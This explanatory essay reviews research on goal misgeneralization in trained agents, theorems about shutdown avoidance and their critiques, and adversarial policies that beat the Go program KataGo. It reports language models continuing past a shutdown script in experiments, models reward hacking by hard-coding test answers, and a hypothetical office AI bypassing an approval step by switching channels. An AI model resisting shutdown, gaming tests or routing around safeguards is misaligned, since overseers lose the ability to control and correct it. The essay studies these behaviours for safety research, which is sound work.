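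The preference for colour was also rather accidental. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. They concluded that the agents detected their target through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change what an agent preferred, so a developer who had tested one agent could not rely on the next one to have the same goal.

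In the third game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and was rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. The proxy, collecting keys, was a means to the intended goal of opening chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned the proxy because picking up keys happens more often than opening chests, which makes it easier to learn.

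Sometimes the agent in this game also got distracted by the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the attempt trying to collect them. The agent pursued keys competently overall, but this behavior looks more like the blunders of the Atari agents, so one agent can show both kinds of failure.

### A guide that leads the wrong way

Shah and colleagues produced the two failures separately in a single agent. In a three-dimensional world with obstacles, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one attempt to the next. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner disappeared.

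When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was a capability failure. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but followed the partner to one wrong sphere after another. It lost points each time and scored far below an agent that moved at random. For someone who needs the agent's failures to be harmless, the first failure is much better than the second.

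This agent had advantages over the CoinRun agents. It could learn an order for visiting the spheres from its partner within a single attempt, which is a form of in-context adaptation. It also observed its past reward, so in principle it could have worked out that it was visiting the wrong spheres. Shah and colleagues say that the ideal agent would have stopped following its partner at the first penalty and explored, but theirs never did.

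Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, showed a similar pattern. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of arithmetic problems with two unknowns, in which the computer asked for each unknown and then gave the answer. With one or three unknowns, the model still asked the right number of questions. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It acted as though it had to ask at least one question, as the computer had in every example.

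Shah and colleagues found the misleading-partner case in an agent that another team had built for a different purpose, but they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization. They acknowledge that such examples show the failure can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

### More varied training as a remedy

The obvious remedy is to include training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy require different behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, their agent went for the coin far more reliably in the tests, and raising that percentage helped more. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within only the last fifth of the level was enough to train agents that collected coins anywhere.

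The variety in training has to be of the right kind. The original agent practised on 100,000 different levels, but it could not learn to tell the coin from the end of the level because the two were always together. The remedy worked more slowly in the cheese maze. The researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually made the region larger. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner was unreliable by then.

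In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, training lacked variety in how long attempts lasted. Their agent collected apples for reward and picked up shields that protected it from monsters. It trained on attempts of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In attempts of 200 steps, agents often destroyed all the monsters, and this one then kept collecting shields it no longer needed and neglected the apples. An agent trained on attempts of 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

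Rare exceptions may not be enough to correct a wrong goal if training optimizes only the average score. Suppose one training level in a thousand has its coin moved. An agent that misses every such coin loses at most 0.1% of its average score, so training does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies an alternative based on regret, the difference between the best possible score in an environment and the agent's own score. Minimax regret training tries to minimize the largest regret in any environment, so one kind of level where the agent does badly can dominate training even if it is rare. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training comes close to the best average score, but not when it comes close to the smallest maximum regret. In its experiments on small grid worlds, training on randomly generated levels still produced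 wrong goals. Current methods that choose levels by regret were more robust, though they did not always find the minimax regret policy.

Another approach is to let the agent ask for help. Trinh and Nguyen gave their CoinRun agent a supervisor to consult in unfamiliar situations, and this consistently improved its performance. However, with the methods that used its internal state to decide when to ask, the agent asked only after it had already made mistakes. If the network doesn't represent the coin, its internal state gives those methods no sign that the coin is in a strange place.

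Every remedy that adds variety requires somebody to think of the relevant variation, or at least to build a level generator that can produce it. Shah and colleagues consider this the core difficulty, because many conditions always stay the same throughout training. They imagine an AI assistant that learned to schedule a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. It might keep booking restaurants during the pandemic, and even try to talk her out of a video call.

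The absence of a new safeguard is also constant throughout training. If an office system has only worked without an approval step, "get the message sent" and "get the message sent if the company approves" have earned the same reward, so developers can't tell from its scores which one it learned. They could fix this by including approval steps in training, but then the safeguard would no longer be new. More varied training also made the agents of Cobbe and colleagues better at unseen levels, so developers who add variety to correct a system's goals should expect the system to become somewhat less brittle too.

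### Preferences among unfamiliar objects

In the moved-coin test, one agent pursued one substitute goal. Brown and Young (2026) asked in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* whether agents have consistent preferences across many unfamiliar situations, and how those preferences depend on training.

Brown and Young trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had a single target. The other 96 learned one target and then trained again on a second, which was sometimes the same as the first. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. For the tests, Brown and Young added one new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They put each pair in 100 mazes and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. In training,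 the agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects, so their training did not require consistent choices.

Brown and Young tested for consistency by giving each object a score for each agent. The scores should predict the agent's choices through the formula

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is a demanding assumption, because 24 numbers have to account for 276 comparisons. If an agent tended to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores could fit its behaviour. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the favourite in the rest. Their predictions were right for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, where guessing would get about half. That average covers 298 agents, including 190 more whose training mazes could also contain a distracting object, and excludes pairs in which the two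 objects were nearly tied.

This is good evidence that the agents did not behave erratically in unfamiliar mazes, but weaker evidence that they were planning. An agent strongly attracted to crosses and slightly attracted to anything red would produce a tidy ranking without comparing any plans. Agents also typically didn't pursue most of the objects, though those trained with more colours and shapes were less selective.

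Shape generally mattered more than colour to these agents, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. The disagreement isn't very surprising, given how arbitrary the colour preference turned out to be, but it means that neither result is a safe guide to the goals of a different system.

Preferences from the first stage of training often outlasted the second. An agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still had a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds. To check that this held generally, Brown and Young compared agents whose first target had a certain feature with agents whose first target lacked it but whose training was otherwise the same. Agents that had started with the feature valued it much more, even when their second target lacked it. When the two targets shared a feature, the agent's preference for it grew stronger, and the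 agent learned to value the second target's other feature much less than it otherwise would have.

They explain these effects with a simple model, which they call latent policy gradients. An object's value to the agent is roughly the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on a target raises the values of its features until the target as a whole reaches a fixed level, and then stops. Suppose that this level is 10 and that an agent trained on a blue cross values blue at 4 and crosses at 6. If it trains next on a red cross, the cross already contributes 6, so there are only 4 points left to gain, and red and cross have to share them. Nothing pushes the value of blue back down. (In the full model, features can also affect each other's values, and some are easier to learn than others.)

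Brown and Young also tested the model on training histories they had not used to fit it. Its average error was 0.153, where zero is a perfect prediction. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.207, and one that assigned every outcome equal probability had an error of 0.368. So an agent's latest training is not enough to predict its goals.

Companies train their most advanced systems in several stages, and some of the later stages are supposed to shape a system's values. If early goals persist in these systems too, final training that teaches a system to respect approval steps could leave an older goal in place. But the mazes made it easy for an early goal to persist. In the runs that Brown and Young analysed for this effect, the second stage contained only the new target, so the agent was never penalised for still preferring blue diamonds. They also used only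 one small type of network, with 4.8 million weights, and trained each agent only once.

### Competent failures and the argument from brittleness

The argument from brittleness relies on a record of agents that mostly failed outside their training. When the coin in CoinRun was moved, the agent failed at the designers' goal but still acted competently. It avoided lethal hazards and reached the end of levels it had never seen. Anyone relying on its incompetence for protection would not have been protected, so the case should not be counted as a capability failure.

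The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that getting round a new safeguard requires adapting. Suppose the company's approval step covers email but not chat, and the office system sent thousands of chat messages during training. If its goal is to get messages delivered, it could switch to chat using only skills it has practised. Langosco and colleagues worry about far more serious versions of this, in which a highly advanced system with a wrong goal prevents its operators from shutting it down.

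But the skills that carried over in these experiments were all ones the agents had practised. The test levels had the same kinds of enemies and obstacles as the training levels, and moving the coin did not change how the character ran or jumped. The passable wall did change the rules, but it removed an obstacle, and the agent got through by doing what it had always done. When success required different behaviour, the agents did not find it. The agent at the far wall kept jumping with the coin behind it, and the agent with the misleading partner kept following that partner while its score fell.

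No agent here overcame a new kind of obstacle, and the experiments were not designed to test whether one could. Testing that would require putting an unfamiliar barrier between the agent and the right-hand end of the level and seeing whether the agent found another way there.

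## A proof about shutdown in a situation never met in training

The coin was always at the end of the level during the CoinRun agent's training, so nothing in that training could settle whether the agent would later go for the coin or the end of the level. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) studies what this kind of ambiguity implies for a trained agent that can choose whether to shut down in a situation it never met in training. It proves that, under several simplifying assumptions, most of the goals the agent could have learned would lead it to keep running. Shutdown is perhaps the most basic safeguard, but the theorem does not answer the argument from brittleness, because the proof assumes that the agent still acts competently in the new situation, which is what that argument denies.

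### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar use a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent takes an action, which moves it to another state. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state, and an agent with that goal tries to collect as much reward as it can. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step the agent waits for it, so later rewards count for less.

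The agent visited only some of these states in training. The training-compatible goal set contains every goal for which the trained agent's action in each visited state is the best one available. For CoinRun, the set includes a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level. It also includes stranger goals, such as one that rewards reaching the coin in its usual place but rewards standing still when the coin is anywhere else. All of these goals would have produced the same behaviour in training.

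This leaves the rewards in unvisited states free to vary. Swapping the rewards of two unvisited states in a compatible goal doesn't change the agent's rewards in training, so Krakovna and Kramar count the new goal as compatible too. This inference is safest when the agent could not have reached those states in training, as is the case when they involve a safeguard that developers added afterwards. If the agent could have reached them but stayed away, a goal with a huge reward there would not fit its behaviour.

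### Swapping the rewards

In the new state, one action shuts the agent down by taking it with certainty to a terminal state, where it collects that state's reward once and can do nothing more. Every other action leads somewhere else. Some of the states the agent can reach are recurrent, meaning that some way of acting will always bring the agent back to them, so it can collect their rewards repeatedly.

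The value of coming back depends on the expected discounted visit count:

V = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) · 1(the agent is in the recurrent state at step t) ], summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

The term 1(…) equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. V grows without limit as γ approaches 1, but the proof requires only that V > 1.

1. Take a compatible goal for which shutting down is best. The shutdown state's reward must be at least V times the recurrent state's reward, or the agent would do better to carry on.
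2. Since V is greater than 1, the shutdown state has the larger reward of the two.
3. Swap the two rewards. The agent visited neither state in training, so the new goal is still compatible.
4. Carrying on is now worth at least V times the larger reward, while shutting down is worth only the smaller one. An agent with the new goal carries on.

If n recurrent states have a visit count above 1, there are n such swaps, and each produces a different goal. Two shutdown-favouring goals can never lead to the same new goal, because the position of the large reward shows which swap to undo. So among goals that arrange the same rewards in different ways, at least n avoid shutdown for every one that favours it:

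share of goals that avoid shutdown ≥ n / (n + 1)

The count leaves out goals for which the two choices are equally good.

For example, suppose the agent can either shut down or walk into one of four rooms and stay there for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, the visit count for a room is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. Suppose also that one of the five places has a reward of 20 and each of the others has a reward of 1. There are then five possible goals, depending on where the 20 is:

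| Place with the reward of 20 | Value of shutting down | Value of the best room | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown state | 20 | 10 | Shut down |
| Room A | 1 | 200 | Carry on |
| Room B | 1 | 200 | Carry on |
| Room C | 1 | 200 | Carry on |
| Room D | 1 | 200 | Carry on |

(The values all omit the same factor of γ.) The agent avoids shutdown under four of the five goals, which matches the 80% minimum that the formula gives for n = 4. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying in a room with a reward of 1 would be worth 100, and the agent would avoid shutdown under all five goals.

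### What each assumption does

| Assumption | Its part in the proof |
|---|---|
| The agent has learned a goal | The agent's choice in the new state follows from a list of rewards |
| The goal is a random draw from the compatible set | The share of goals, such as 80%, becomes a probability |
| Discounting is slight | The visit count is above 1 even for states that are far away or that the agent can seldom revisit |
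| No training state can be reached from the new one | Every swap involves only unvisited states, so the new goal still fits the training |
| No reward is negative | Carrying on never costs the agent anything |
| States and actions are finite in number | The goals in each group can be counted |

Discounting matters most when the alternatives to shutdown are far off. If a room were ten steps away, its visit count would be about 3.9 with a discount factor of 0.9, but only about 0.004 with a factor of 0.5, so the swap would not work with the lower factor.

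Changing the sign of the rewards can reverse the conclusion. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes earlier work on an agent whose rewards are negative everywhere except in the shutdown state, where the reward is zero. This agent shuts down as soon as it can.

The assumption about training states fits some safeguards badly. For example, if the office system removed its approval step, it might return to the conditions it trained in. The theorem as stated does not cover that case, though the same swaps should still work for any recurrent states the system has never visited.

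### Where brittleness comes in

The proof also assumes that the agent will choose the best action for its goal in a state it has never seen. This assumption is false when an agent has a capability failure, as the Pong agents did. In the four-room example, such an agent might shut down by mistake even though its goal put the 20 in Room A. It might also carry on when its goal favoured shutting down. So if agents are brittle, we can't use the theorem to predict what they will do, but it doesn't follow that they will shut down.

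Choosing the best action is a very high standard. As Gunter and colleagues point out, whether a policy is optimal depends on the reward it actually collects, not on whether its choices were sensible given what it believed. Suppose the four rooms were behind a door with a keypad and 10,000 possible codes. An optimal policy would enter the right code on the first try, although no experience could have taught the agent the code. The proof in effect assumes that the agent has perfect knowledge of a place it has never been. Gunter and colleagues think that near-optimal agents for real-world goals are "extremely unlikely to ever be achieved", though they allow that such agents may be possible in constrained settings like chess.

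On the other hand, the agent in the example could be far from optimal and still choose correctly. Carrying on is worth 200 and shutting down is worth 1, so a rough estimate would be enough. The agent would still have to recognize that shutdown ends everything and that the rooms let it continue.

Goal misgeneralization only partly supports the proof's assumption that the agent takes the best action in any new state. The CoinRun agent stayed competent when the coin was moved, but only in skills it had practised.

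People who rely on brittleness expect skills not to carry over to new situations, while Krakovna and Kramar assume that skills carry over perfectly and that rewards in new states could be anything. The CoinRun agent fits neither view very well, because most of its skills carried over and its substitute goal was wrong but far from random.

### Is a random goal a reasonable guess?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any compatible goal. He imagines a person coming across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. The person could walk away, steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children. Listing more bad options hardly lowers the chance that a decent person will walk away, because experience with other animals and other people's property is a good guide. Under the assumption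 Thorstad rejects, each extra bad option would make walking away less likely.

Thorstad thinks the assumption also conflicts with the scientific consensus that leading AI systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. A system might therefore recognize a new shutdown request as similar to familiar ones and honour it. He accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests, and that adding more could make systems safer, but he points out that the theorem does not show this.

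Brown and Young's maze experiments support him on the narrow point. Their agents' preferences among unfamiliar objects depended heavily on the colours and shapes of their training targets, so those preferences were not random draws either. A modest departure from randomness can also greatly change the result. If training made the shutdown-favouring goal in the four-room example 16 times as likely as each of the other four, the agent would shut down 80% of the time. But goals that depend on training may still not be the ones designers want, as the moved coin showed.

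In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises a problem with counting goals. He criticises an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Krakovna and Kramar build on. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. In the four-room example, suppose that Dreamland had 36 states and the agent could stay in any of them. The reward of 20 could then be in any of 40 places, 36 of them in Dreamland, so 90% of the goals would lead the agent to go to Dreamland and stay there.

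Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two options. They can accept this result, in which case developers could solve the problem by offering agents a Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them like a single shutdown state. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, which also weakens the original argument from counting states. The objection seems to apply equally to Krakovna and Kramar's result, since their percentage also depends on how finely the model divides up the alternatives to shutdown.

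Thorstad also objects to a different theorem, by Elliott Thornley, in which an agent can influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button. He argues that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be harmful, and that an agent that cares about people's preferences would take it into account. Krakovna and Kramar's model has no such request, only an action that ends in shutdown. The objection is also reassuring only if the agent cares about what people want, and training may have failed to make it do so.

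Thorstad expects advanced systems to behave well in new situations because their understanding carries over. If he is right that it carries over, the argument from brittleness is weaker. Brittleness may keep weak systems safe and good understanding may keep strong ones safe, but neither would make a system safe if its skills carried over better than its values.

### Does a trained network optimize any reward?

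Turner has since come to oppose using reward functions to describe what trained agents want. In 2022 he argued that reward is not the optimization target of agents trained by methods such as PPO. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin will become better at noticing rubbish and more inclined to move it, but it won't necessarily value the reward itself, or press a button that delivers reward if it finds one.

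Krakovna and Kramar cite this argument and accept that the agent may not learn to optimize the training reward, but they assume that it optimizes some reward function from the compatible set. Turner considers even this unlikely for real networks, and has illustrated the problem with the mouse that learned to find cheese in one corner of a maze. Most of the goals compatible with its training assign arbitrary rewards once the cheese is somewhere else, such as a reward for only the bottom-left square. Very few would send the mouse to the top right, where it actually tended to go. He thinks it is better to expect an agent to develop motivations connected with whatever usually accompanied its reward.

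Krakovna replied that the compatible set was not meant to predict an agent's behaviour in general. She thinks it can still predict a tendency to seek power, and that agents with the looser motivations Turner describes would probably have this tendency too. Another participant pointed out that a network can act optimally for a reward function without explicitly representing one. Turner answered that people can describe almost any behaviour as optimal for something after the fact, so the assumption should be judged by whether it predicts behaviour in advance. He still expects goal-directed systems to find power useful, but he doesn't think this theorem is a valid argument for that expectation.

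In another reply to Turner's claim about reward, a critic argued that even a simple training algorithm can produce a network that learns and plans for itself to get reward. Language models are also known for "reward hacking", such as writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner responds that his argument was about systems that seek the reward signal for its own sake, whereas these models find unintended ways to do a task. He does now think reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned what reward is before reinforcement learning begins.

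If Turner is right, the 80% in the example is not a forecast about any real agent. But an agent made up of habits and loose motivations could still get past a safeguard if its habits happened to work there.

### When the change is small

Krakovna and Kramar treat a state as new if the agent never visited it, however much it resembles a familiar one. Gunter and colleagues consider a new environment that differs only slightly from one where the agent is known to shut down. They measure the difference by comparing the two environments' rewards and where actions lead in each. They assume that in the familiar environment, every policy within some margin of the best one shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, as long as it does not "play dead".

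An agent plays dead when it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Adding such a state may be an arbitrarily small change to the environment, yet it can turn an agent that always shuts down into one that never does. Similarly, a new safeguard with a loophole could be almost identical to one that works.

Gunter and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast the probability of shutting down can fall as a model's inputs move away from those in testing. The result applies even to policies that don't optimize any reward, including language models under certain conditions, so it avoids Turner's objection. But it requires a model that already shuts down reliably in testing, and the guarantee weakens as the inputs change more.

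### Preferring to carry on and being able to

In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent shuts down only if it chooses to. Operators who cut the power to a computer don't give the program that choice. If they locked all four rooms in the example, every action would lead to shutdown. The agent would then shut down whatever its goal, even though the large reward would still be in a room under four of the five goals.

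A lock with a weakness is closer to the problem of new safeguards, but the theorem can't show whether a real agent would find the weakness. Turner and colleagues made a similar assumption about ability in 2021, in a passage that Thorstad quotes, when they wrote that agents of the kind they studied would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". For the office system, the theorem is relevant at most to whether the system would prefer its messages to go out without approval. The argument from brittleness is about whether the system could find another channel, so it could hold even if the theorem applied to real systems.

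Some language models have got past a shutdown mechanism in experiments. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a script to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the script would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 still answered further questions in 88% to 95% of attempts. Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

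Thorstad doubts that this is strong evidence of a general resistance to shutdown. The models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutting down mattered, and most of the thirteen showed little resistance. A team at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when a firm instruction also explained how to shut down. The original experiment is better evidence that models are able to avoid shutdown, since several found a way to continue. But models trained to program routinely work around scripts, so the shutdown mechanism may have been more familiar to them than a new safeguard would be.

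## KataGo beaten by an opponent that loses to amateurs

The proof about shutdown assumes that an agent will pick the best action in a situation it has never been in. Run-time search is one way to get closer to that standard. The Pong and CoinRun agents had no built-in search, but the Go program KataGo examines thousands of positions before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) still trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games.

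In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones don't move once they are on the board. A player captures a group of connected enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, which are the empty points next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy head gives every possible next move a probability, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo is about as strong as a weak professional when it plays directly from the policy head, without search.

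Normally it also runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time:

1. Start from the current position and walk down the tree, choosing a move for each side in turn.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and get the network's estimate of who is winning. If the game is over there, use the actual result.
3. Update the average estimate for every position along the path.
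4. Repeat until the allowance of visits runs out, then play a move that the search examined often, usually the one it examined most.

Visits are the number of positions the program examines in this way before each move. In the first step, when it is KataGo's turn in position x, the walk goes to the next position c with the largest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average estimate of KataGo's chances over c and all the positions examined beyond it. π(c) is the policy head's probability for the move that leads to c, S is the number of positions examined at and beyond a given point, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has examined little. When it is the opponent's turn, the walk subtracts the second term and takes the move with the smallest result,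 which is the best move for the opponent.

For example, take α = 1 and suppose the search has examined 50 positions beyond move A and 9 beyond move B. A has an average of 0.60 and a probability of 0.5, while B has an average of 0.55 and a probability of 0.4. A scores about 0.68 and B about 0.86, so the next walk tries B. A third move with a probability of 0.001 would get a bonus of less than 0.01 even if the search had never tried it. The search might ignore that move for a long time, which is sensible if the policy head's estimate is accurate.

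KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted the policy head to imitate the results of the search, and the value head to predict the winner. As the network improved, so did the search, which then gave the network better examples to imitate. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than the best human players when its search uses more than about 128 visits per move.

### Training against a frozen opponent

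An adversarial policy is an agent trained to beat one fixed opponent by exploiting its weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, using it on simulated robots. Because the opponent's weights are frozen, its behaviour is part of the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for ways to beat it.

In one of their games, a two-legged robot tries to run past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner's policy responded with poor actions. The runner was losing because of what it observed, since it beat the same adversary 99% of the time when the researchers replaced its view of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical one.

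Gleave and colleagues also tested whether any unfamiliar opponent could beat the trained agents. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games against this runner, and the same was true in two wrestling games. In a penalty shootout, such opponents won 30% to 50% of games. Most of the victims could therefore handle unfamiliar behaviour that hadn't been optimized against them.

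Wang and colleagues combined this idea with KataGo's training method. Their adversary started with random weights and played against a frozen KataGo, learning only from its own turns. It also used tree search, but when the search reached KataGo's turn, it sampled the move from KataGo's network. The researchers could run positions through that network but had no direct access to its weights.

The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, they gave it a stronger opponent, first using later versions of KataGo and then versions that searched more, up to 131,072 visits per move.

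The first successful adversary exploited the way a Go game ends, which is when both players pass. KataGo was trained and set up to use a scoring rule for computers that doesn't remove stones just because they look doomed. The adversary secured one corner, scattered a few doomed stones through KataGo's territory, and passed. KataGo passed as well and lost, because the stray stones stopped its territory from counting. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only about 1% of these games. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost every game. A second adversary, trained against the altered program, found a more serious weakness.

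Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues at DeepMind independently developed a similar method. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), they trained an agent to exploit a copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows. Wang and colleagues report that this agent won 90% of Go games when the copy played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. They estimate that the copy's strength at 800 visits was between that of a top-300 player and slightly superhuman, so their own result is clearer evidence about superhuman play.

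### Surrounding the ring

Suppose KataGo plays black. The adversary starts by placing a small clump of white stones in one quarter of the board, where it looks lost. KataGo surrounds the clump, and its black stones eventually join up in a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, so the black stones lie between two groups of white stones. When the ring runs out of liberties, the adversary captures all of it and wins. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack.

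In one game, KataGo had 1,600 visits per move. Before move 10, it estimated its chance of winning at above 90%, which was reasonable because the adversary had opened badly. The adversary began the clump at move 20 and started to surround the ring at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time until move 189, with moves that a person who had played for a few months might have found. After that the ring was lost, though play continued for another 109 moves.

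In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% almost throughout. The estimate then dropped sharply, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates changed much more gradually.

David Wu, who created KataGo, hypothesizes that the network counts a ring-shaped group's liberties several times and so rates the group as very safe. To count a large group's liberties, the network has to pass information along the chain of stones. In a ring, the information can go all the way round and start again, and the network may have no mechanism for excluding points it has already counted. Wang and colleagues tested pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, so that only one contained a closed ring. The state of the game was almost the same in both, but KataGo's evaluations could differ dramatically. This supports the idea that the ring itself causes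 the error, though it doesn't prove that the network is double-counting.

Such rings are very rare in normal play. When KataGo played against itself, neither side tried to build and capture them, so it lost few games because of the mistake, and training did little to correct it. People had used KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness.

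### The results

These are the adversary's results against the ordinary version of KataGo, without the restriction on passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and giving it more did not help. At ten million visits, KataGo would need over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rows are less certain than the others because 50 games are too few to be sure the fall from 82% to 72% is real. In the games at ten million visits, KataGo also split its search into 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken it for the same number of visits.

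The adversary does not play Go well. A novice on the team beat it as both Black and White, and it ended up with a beginner's ranking after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. Among the example games on *Cyclic attack*, a page of the project's website, most of its wins against KataGo at 4,096 visits were by more than 100 points, and its two losses were by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to get KataGo to build a ring, so it has almost nothing left if the capture fails.

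Training the adversary took about a million games and about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Much of that computing went into running KataGo's own search during practice. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The 14% is far less than building a rival to KataGo would normally take, but far more than anyone would use by accident. Timbers and colleagues suggest judging an agent partly by how much training it takes to exploit it. Worst-case results alone don't separate a strong chess program that loses to one clever line from a program that always resigns, even though the first is clearly the better player.

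Wu has since added ring positions to KataGo's training, although a retrained adversary still beat a version from May 2024 in 56% of games at 65,536 visits, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*

### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, with no further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These low rates suggest that much of what the adversary had learned was specific to KataGo. But it was also at a disadvantage, because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of those of the program it was playing. It is also remarkable that a player of beginner strength won any games against these programs, since the best humans almost never do.

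The attack transferred much better when a person carried it out. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method by studying records of the adversary's games. He won 14 of 15 games, without help from a computer, against a KataGo program that was then the strongest available on the public server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the method against several more programs.

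Leela Zero therefore has the same kind of weakness as KataGo, even though the adversary rarely exploited it. Pelrine understood why the attack works and could adapt it to a different opponent. The adversary had weights tuned to one opponent and could not detect during a game that it was facing another.

### Why searching further did not save KataGo

Tree search relies on the network to estimate who is winning, except in positions where the game has ended, where it uses the actual result. If the network misjudges rings, it misjudges them in nearly every position the search examines, and averaging thousands of these estimates doesn't correct an error they all share.

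Suppose a ring is eight moves from capture. A walk that stops after five moves leaves the ring on the board, and the network may again return a 99% chance of winning. To get a correct estimate, the search has to continue until the ring is captured or the capture is close enough for the network to detect. With about 150 legal moves at each turn, there are roughly 260 million billion sequences of eight moves, so the search can try only some of them. It chooses moves using the policy head's probabilities and the estimates so far, and neither is likely to favour a move that defends a group the network rates as safe.

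Search did protect KataGo from the passing trick. The adversary that used it couldn't win once KataGo had at least 32 visits per move. This may be partly because the adversary had practised only against KataGo without search. The trick was also easy for search to detect. The game ended as soon as KataGo passed, so search could look one move ahead and find the actual result instead of relying on the network's estimate.

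Go programs had similar trouble before anyone discovered the cyclic attack. The ladder is one of the first tactics beginners learn. A group runs diagonally across the board with only one way to escape at each step, but the outcome may depend on a stone dozens of moves away. Programs sometimes misjudged ladders even with thousands of visits per move. KataGo avoids the problem because Wu wrote separate code that works out ladders and gives the answer to the network. That fix depends on someone knowing about the weakness in advance.

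### How much search did help

With unlimited visits, a tree search would play perfectly even with a bad network. KataGo lost less often as its visits increased, but better judgement may not fully explain this. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo with more search might do better simply because the adversary predicts it less well, or because it happens to build fewer rings.

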